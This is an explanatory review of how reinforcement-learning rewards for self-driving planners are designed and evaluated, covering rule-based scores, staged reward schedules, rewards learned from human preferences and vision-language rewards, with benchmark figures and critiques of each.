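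The trajectory score barely changes when the car goes too fast in the first part of a drive. Increasing the speed in the first part of recorded human drives by 1 metre per second, while leaving the rest alone, changed the score by less than 0.001 on average. Training on the score therefore did not correct the excess speed.

HA-RL keeps the recorded camera images but updates the car's speed and position according to its own plans, and scores the resulting drive. It also gives a higher reward when the first part of each plan changes speed about as much as human drivers do. By itself, scoring the executed drive raised the success rate to 94.4 per cent, with the same rules and weights as before. The failure had little to do with priorities, and a rulebook that scored whole plans would probably have had the same fault.

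The test has only 90 four-second events, half of them chosen because the released model failed in them. The drop from 84.4 to 78.1 per cent is about six events. The reversal also did not appear when the team repeated the experiment on NAVSIM scenes, where the trajectory reward raised closed-loop success from 88.3 to 89.6 per cent and HA-RL raised it to 90.9.

Other closed-loop tests also cast doubt on high NAVSIM scores. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao et al., 2026) tested six leading models on ordinary turns in three photorealistic simulators. For the four models with a score on NAVSIM's second version, plans succeeded on 86 to 95 per cent of that benchmark's turns. In closed loop, the same four passed between 9 and 68 per cent, depending on the model and simulator. In most failures, the car drifted a few degrees off course inside the junction and did not recover, for reasons unrelated to traffic. Correcting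 each plan's heading, usually by less than 2 degrees, fixed about half of the failed turns on which the team tried it.

Only some of these models used rule-based scores as rewards, so the failures are stronger evidence against the score as a measure of driving than against reinforcement learning. The team's own remedy needed no reward. They used a form of distillation, in which a lane-keeping model drove in one of the simulators while a teacher supplied the right path for the situations it got into. After this and an earlier round of training on recordings, the model's pass rate in that simulator had risen from 19 to 76 per cent.

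*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compared scores on NAVSIM with scores on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark in CARLA. NAVSIM's collision score correlated only 0.45 with the closed-loop result, and its progress score was a better predictor. The strongest models all score above 98 per cent on collisions, which leaves little variation to correlate, and Bench2Drive penalises slow driving heavily. The low correlation therefore doesn't show that avoiding collisions is unimportant.

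### Changing the reward during training

If progress and safety conflict within one score, developers can emphasise them at different times. In *Sometimes You Gotta Run Before You Can Walk*, Ye, Sun and colleagues (2026) begin with the plain NAVSIM score, which they regard as favouring progress, and call this stage "Run". In the later "Walk" stage, a plan earns nothing if it fails a safety check. Otherwise it earns

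no collision + on road + endpoint

where the endpoint term falls from 1 to 0 as the plan's last position gets further from where the human driver ended up.

The order is based on a preliminary experiment. When trained from the start on only safety and endpoint terms, the model stayed cautious and improved slowly. When trained on only the NAVSIM score, it quickly made more progress but also collided and left the road more often, and its total score fell well below the starting value. This drop is odd, since the model was trained to raise that score. GRPO's scaling may partly explain it, because small gains in progress in many easy scenes can outweigh crashes in a few hard ones.

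The team applied the schedule to two existing planners. AutoDrive-P³ had originally trained with safety first, and ReCogDrive with a mixture throughout.

| Planner | Schedule | Progress | No collision | On road | Time to collision | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDrive-P³ | Original | 83.7 | 98.9 | 97.7 | 96.6 | 90.2 |
| AutoDrive-P³ | Run, then Walk | 88.9 | 98.6 | 97.3 | 95.5 | 91.8 |
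| ReCogDrive | Original | 86.5 | 98.1 | 97.7 | 94.9 | 90.6 |
| ReCogDrive | Run, then Walk | 85.9 | 98.6 | 97.9 | 95.8 | 91.0 |

ReCogDrive and AutoDrive-P³ both achieved higher total scores with 40 to 50 per cent less reinforcement learning, but for opposite reasons. ReCogDrive became safer and slightly slower. AutoDrive-P³ made much more progress but got slightly worse on all three safety measures, which the total score alone does not show.

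The Walk reward can also rank a plan that hits a bollard above one that hits nothing. NAVSIM gives a collision with a static object 0.5 instead of 0, so the plan that hits the bollard still passes the safety check. If that plan ends where the human did, it earns 0.5 + 1 + 1 = 2.5 points. A plan that hits nothing but stops well short of the human's endpoint earns 1 + 1 + 0 = 2. This preference order is wrong by the audit's standard, and anyone can find the error because the team published the formula.

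### Learning the reward from people

Supporters of learned rewards argue that some qualities of good driving are hard to express in this kind of formula. Yang and colleagues cite whether a lane change looks natural and whether a car gives way at the right moment. People recognise these qualities easily but would struggle to define them for a computer.

*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward from expert driving. In a simple version, a designer lists the reward's terms and an algorithm searches for weights under which the expert's drives score higher than the alternatives. Suppose human drivers lose 2 seconds to pass a cyclist with an extra metre of clearance. If the reward deducts 1 point per second, any clearance weight above 2 points per metre is consistent with their choice. Weights of 3 and 300 fit this data equally well, but they would lead to very different behaviour on a narrow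 road.

In *LORD*, a paper from Bosch's research centres, Ye, Tao and colleagues (2024) consider such methods overly complex when a task has many possible states and actions. A later variant trains a network to distinguish expert behaviour from other behaviour and uses the network's output as the reward, but it needs many expert demonstrations.

Another source is human comparisons. People see two drives and choose the better one, and a network learns a reward R that predicts their choices, usually with the formula

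probability of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^(R(B) − R(A)))

A reward difference of 1 in A's favour corresponds to a 73 per cent chance of choosing A, and a difference of 3 to 95 per cent. *Direct preference optimisation* trains the model without a reward network, making the chosen plan more likely and the rejected plan less likely than under the original model.

Yang and colleagues describe several ways to obtain the comparisons. DriveCritic learns from pairs that people have judged. TakeAD uses moments when an expert took over from the model, which show that something was wrong with the model's plan. VL-DPO uses a model that processes images and text to make the choice. Comparisons provide little information if both drives balance conflicting goals, for example comfort and safety, in the same way.

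Some learned rewards depend on hand-written rules. DriveDPO ranks plans by combining their similarity to human driving with a rule-based safety score. IRL-VLA trains its reward network on labels from the second NAVSIM score, although its name refers to inverse reinforcement learning. If the network reproduces this score accurately, it will also leave out whatever the score omits.

### A human rating with two checkpoints

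Human ratings can still produce a poor score if a program converts them carelessly. Lu and colleagues trained on ratings from a Waymo dataset, in which people rated up to three possible paths for each scene. The standard score compares the model's plan with these paths at only two moments, 3 and 5 seconds ahead, so a plan can match a rated path at both moments but drift away from it in between. The score also uses whichever rated path gives the best result, so a model can learn to favour the paths that are easiest to match.

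Lu and colleagues changed the training reward to close both gaps. They check the plan at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 seconds, and they replace the best match with a weighted average over the rated paths. The weights depend only on the ratings, so the model cannot influence them.

Suppose people rated one path 9 and another 7. Under the standard rule, a plan that matches the second path exactly and is far from the first scores 7. The new rule, at its simplest setting, gives the two paths weights of 0.88 and 0.12, so that plan scores 0.12 × 7 = 0.8, while one that matches the first path scores 0.88 × 9 = 7.9. This pushes the model much more strongly toward the path people liked most, but it also makes a perfectly acceptable alternative look almost worthless.

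On 100 recorded sequences held out from this training, the model's standard score rose from 7.70 to 8.21. Four other models gained less under the same conditions. The test was open-loop, so it cannot show whether small errors build up as they did with the trajectory reward.

### Rewards from language and images

Large pretrained models could reduce the need for human raters. One approach has a language model write the reward function as code. Another uses a vision-language model such as CLIP, which converts images and sentences into lists of numbers and measures how similar those lists are. LORD takes this second approach and rewards an agent for being in a situation unlike the sentence "a collision is happening". It uses an undesirable goal because a collision is easy to recognise, while "drive safely" doesn't describe any particular picture.

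Huang, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *DriveVLM-RL*, use a desirable and an undesirable sentence together. The first says that the road is clear, and the second that two cars have collided. The reward starts from

0.5 × similarity to the first − 0.5 × similarity to the second

If the similarities are 0.30 and 0.20, the result is 0.05. The system rescales the range from −0.1 to 0.2 to run from 0 to 1, so 0.05 becomes 0.5, and it sets the car's target speed to half its maximum.

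When an object detector finds a pedestrian, a cyclist, a motorcycle or an animal, a larger model uses recent camera images to describe the danger in a sentence. A second comparison uses this sentence as the undesirable description. If the camera image has a similarity of 0.20 to the description of a clear road and 0.30 to "a pedestrian is crossing the road ahead", the comparison adds −0.05. This lowers the total to 0 and the target speed to a third of the maximum.

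The reward for each step is the product of four factors: how closely the car matches its target speed, how central it is in its lane, how well it is aligned with the road and how little it sways. A collision brings a large penalty. So the language models determine only the target speed, and the rest is conventional reward shaping by experts. The language models run only during training, which avoids delays on the road.

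Huang and colleagues compared this reward with 11 others in CARLA. They trained each agent three times in one town and tested it there on ten set routes. These are eight of the 12 results:

| Reward | Designed by | Success | Collisions per drive | Collision speed (km/h) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIRL-SAC: −1 for a collision, otherwise 0 | Experts | 0% | 0.07 | 0.3 |
| Chen-SAC: weighted sum | Experts | 50% | 0.50 | 16.0 |
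| ChatScene-PPO: smooth driving | Experts | 40% | 0.60 | 6.1 |
| Revolve | Language model | 40% | 0.60 | 10.3 |
| Revolve-auto | Language model | 40% | 0.60 | 7.8 |
| LORD | Vision-language model | 0% | 0.07 | 1.5 |
| VLM-RL | Vision-language model | 40% | 0.10 | 10.1 |
| DriveVLM-RL | Vision-language model | 57% | 0.20 | 1.8 |

DriveVLM-RL had the highest success rate, but its lead of 7 percentage points over an ordinary weighted sum was smaller than the standard deviations across training runs, which were 15 and 10 points. The difference in collisions is more convincing. About a quarter of DriveVLM-RL's drives failed without a collision, for example because the car strayed from its lane or got stuck.

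Results depended more on the particular reward than on the kind of designer. Four of the six vision-language rewards produced agents that hardly moved and never completed a route. So did the collision penalty alone, which gives no reward for progress. The comparison mixes two learning algorithms, SAC and PPO, so not every difference is due to the reward.

In four unfamiliar towns, the ranking by success rate reversed. ChatScene-PPO, which uses an expert-designed reward, averaged 14.3 per cent, VLM-RL 6.8 and DriveVLM-RL 5.8. DriveVLM-RL still had the slowest collisions, averaging 4.9 km/h compared with about 11 for the other two. Training with visual judgements seems to have made its car slow down near danger, but did not help it find its way through new streets.

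DriveVLM-RL also removed the collision penalty to test whether the visual reward could replace it. During training, its agents hit pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists 476 times on average, compared with 556 times for ChatScene-PPO and 608 for VLM-RL. This was an improvement, but the agents still hit people too often to justify removing the penalty.

### Harder to inspect, and still one number

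The audit by Knox and colleagues needed little more than formulas and arithmetic. A learned reward has no formula that a person can work through this way. To find out whether it scores a crash higher than waiting, engineers have to run the network on examples of both, and the result holds only for those examples. DriveVLM-RL is easier to inspect than most because engineers can read the sentences about danger that it generates. But they cannot check by hand why an image's similarity to a sentence is 0.30 rather than 0.25, and that number determines the target speed.

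Learned rewards can also have gaps. DriveVLM-RL's detector triggers a description for giraffes and zebras but not for fallen cargo. Müller and Kudenko's method limits the damage from the model's errors by using its outputs only as a potential for reward shaping.

The dispute about structure also extends to learned rewards. DriveVLM-RL adds its two comparisons together and multiplies the result by other factors to produce a single number. Huang and colleagues prefer multiplication for the same reason that critics object to unstructured sums. Yang and colleagues find that developers usually still tune the weights of combined rewards by hand and don't always report which terms act as vetoes. They recommend analysing each component of a score separately, since gains in whichever component is easiest to improve can raise the total.

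A designer could combine the two approaches by training one network to score courtesy and another to score comfort, and ranking both scores below written safety rules. The scores would still be hard to explain, but the order of priorities would be explicit, and a wrong courtesy score could not override a rule against collisions.

Some of the most detailed reward formulas come from company researchers. The changes to the human-rated score come from Li Auto, the reward for executed drives from Toyota, and the reward based on undesirable sentences from Bosch. These formulas were published in research papers and are not evidence of how any company trains the software in the cars it sells.
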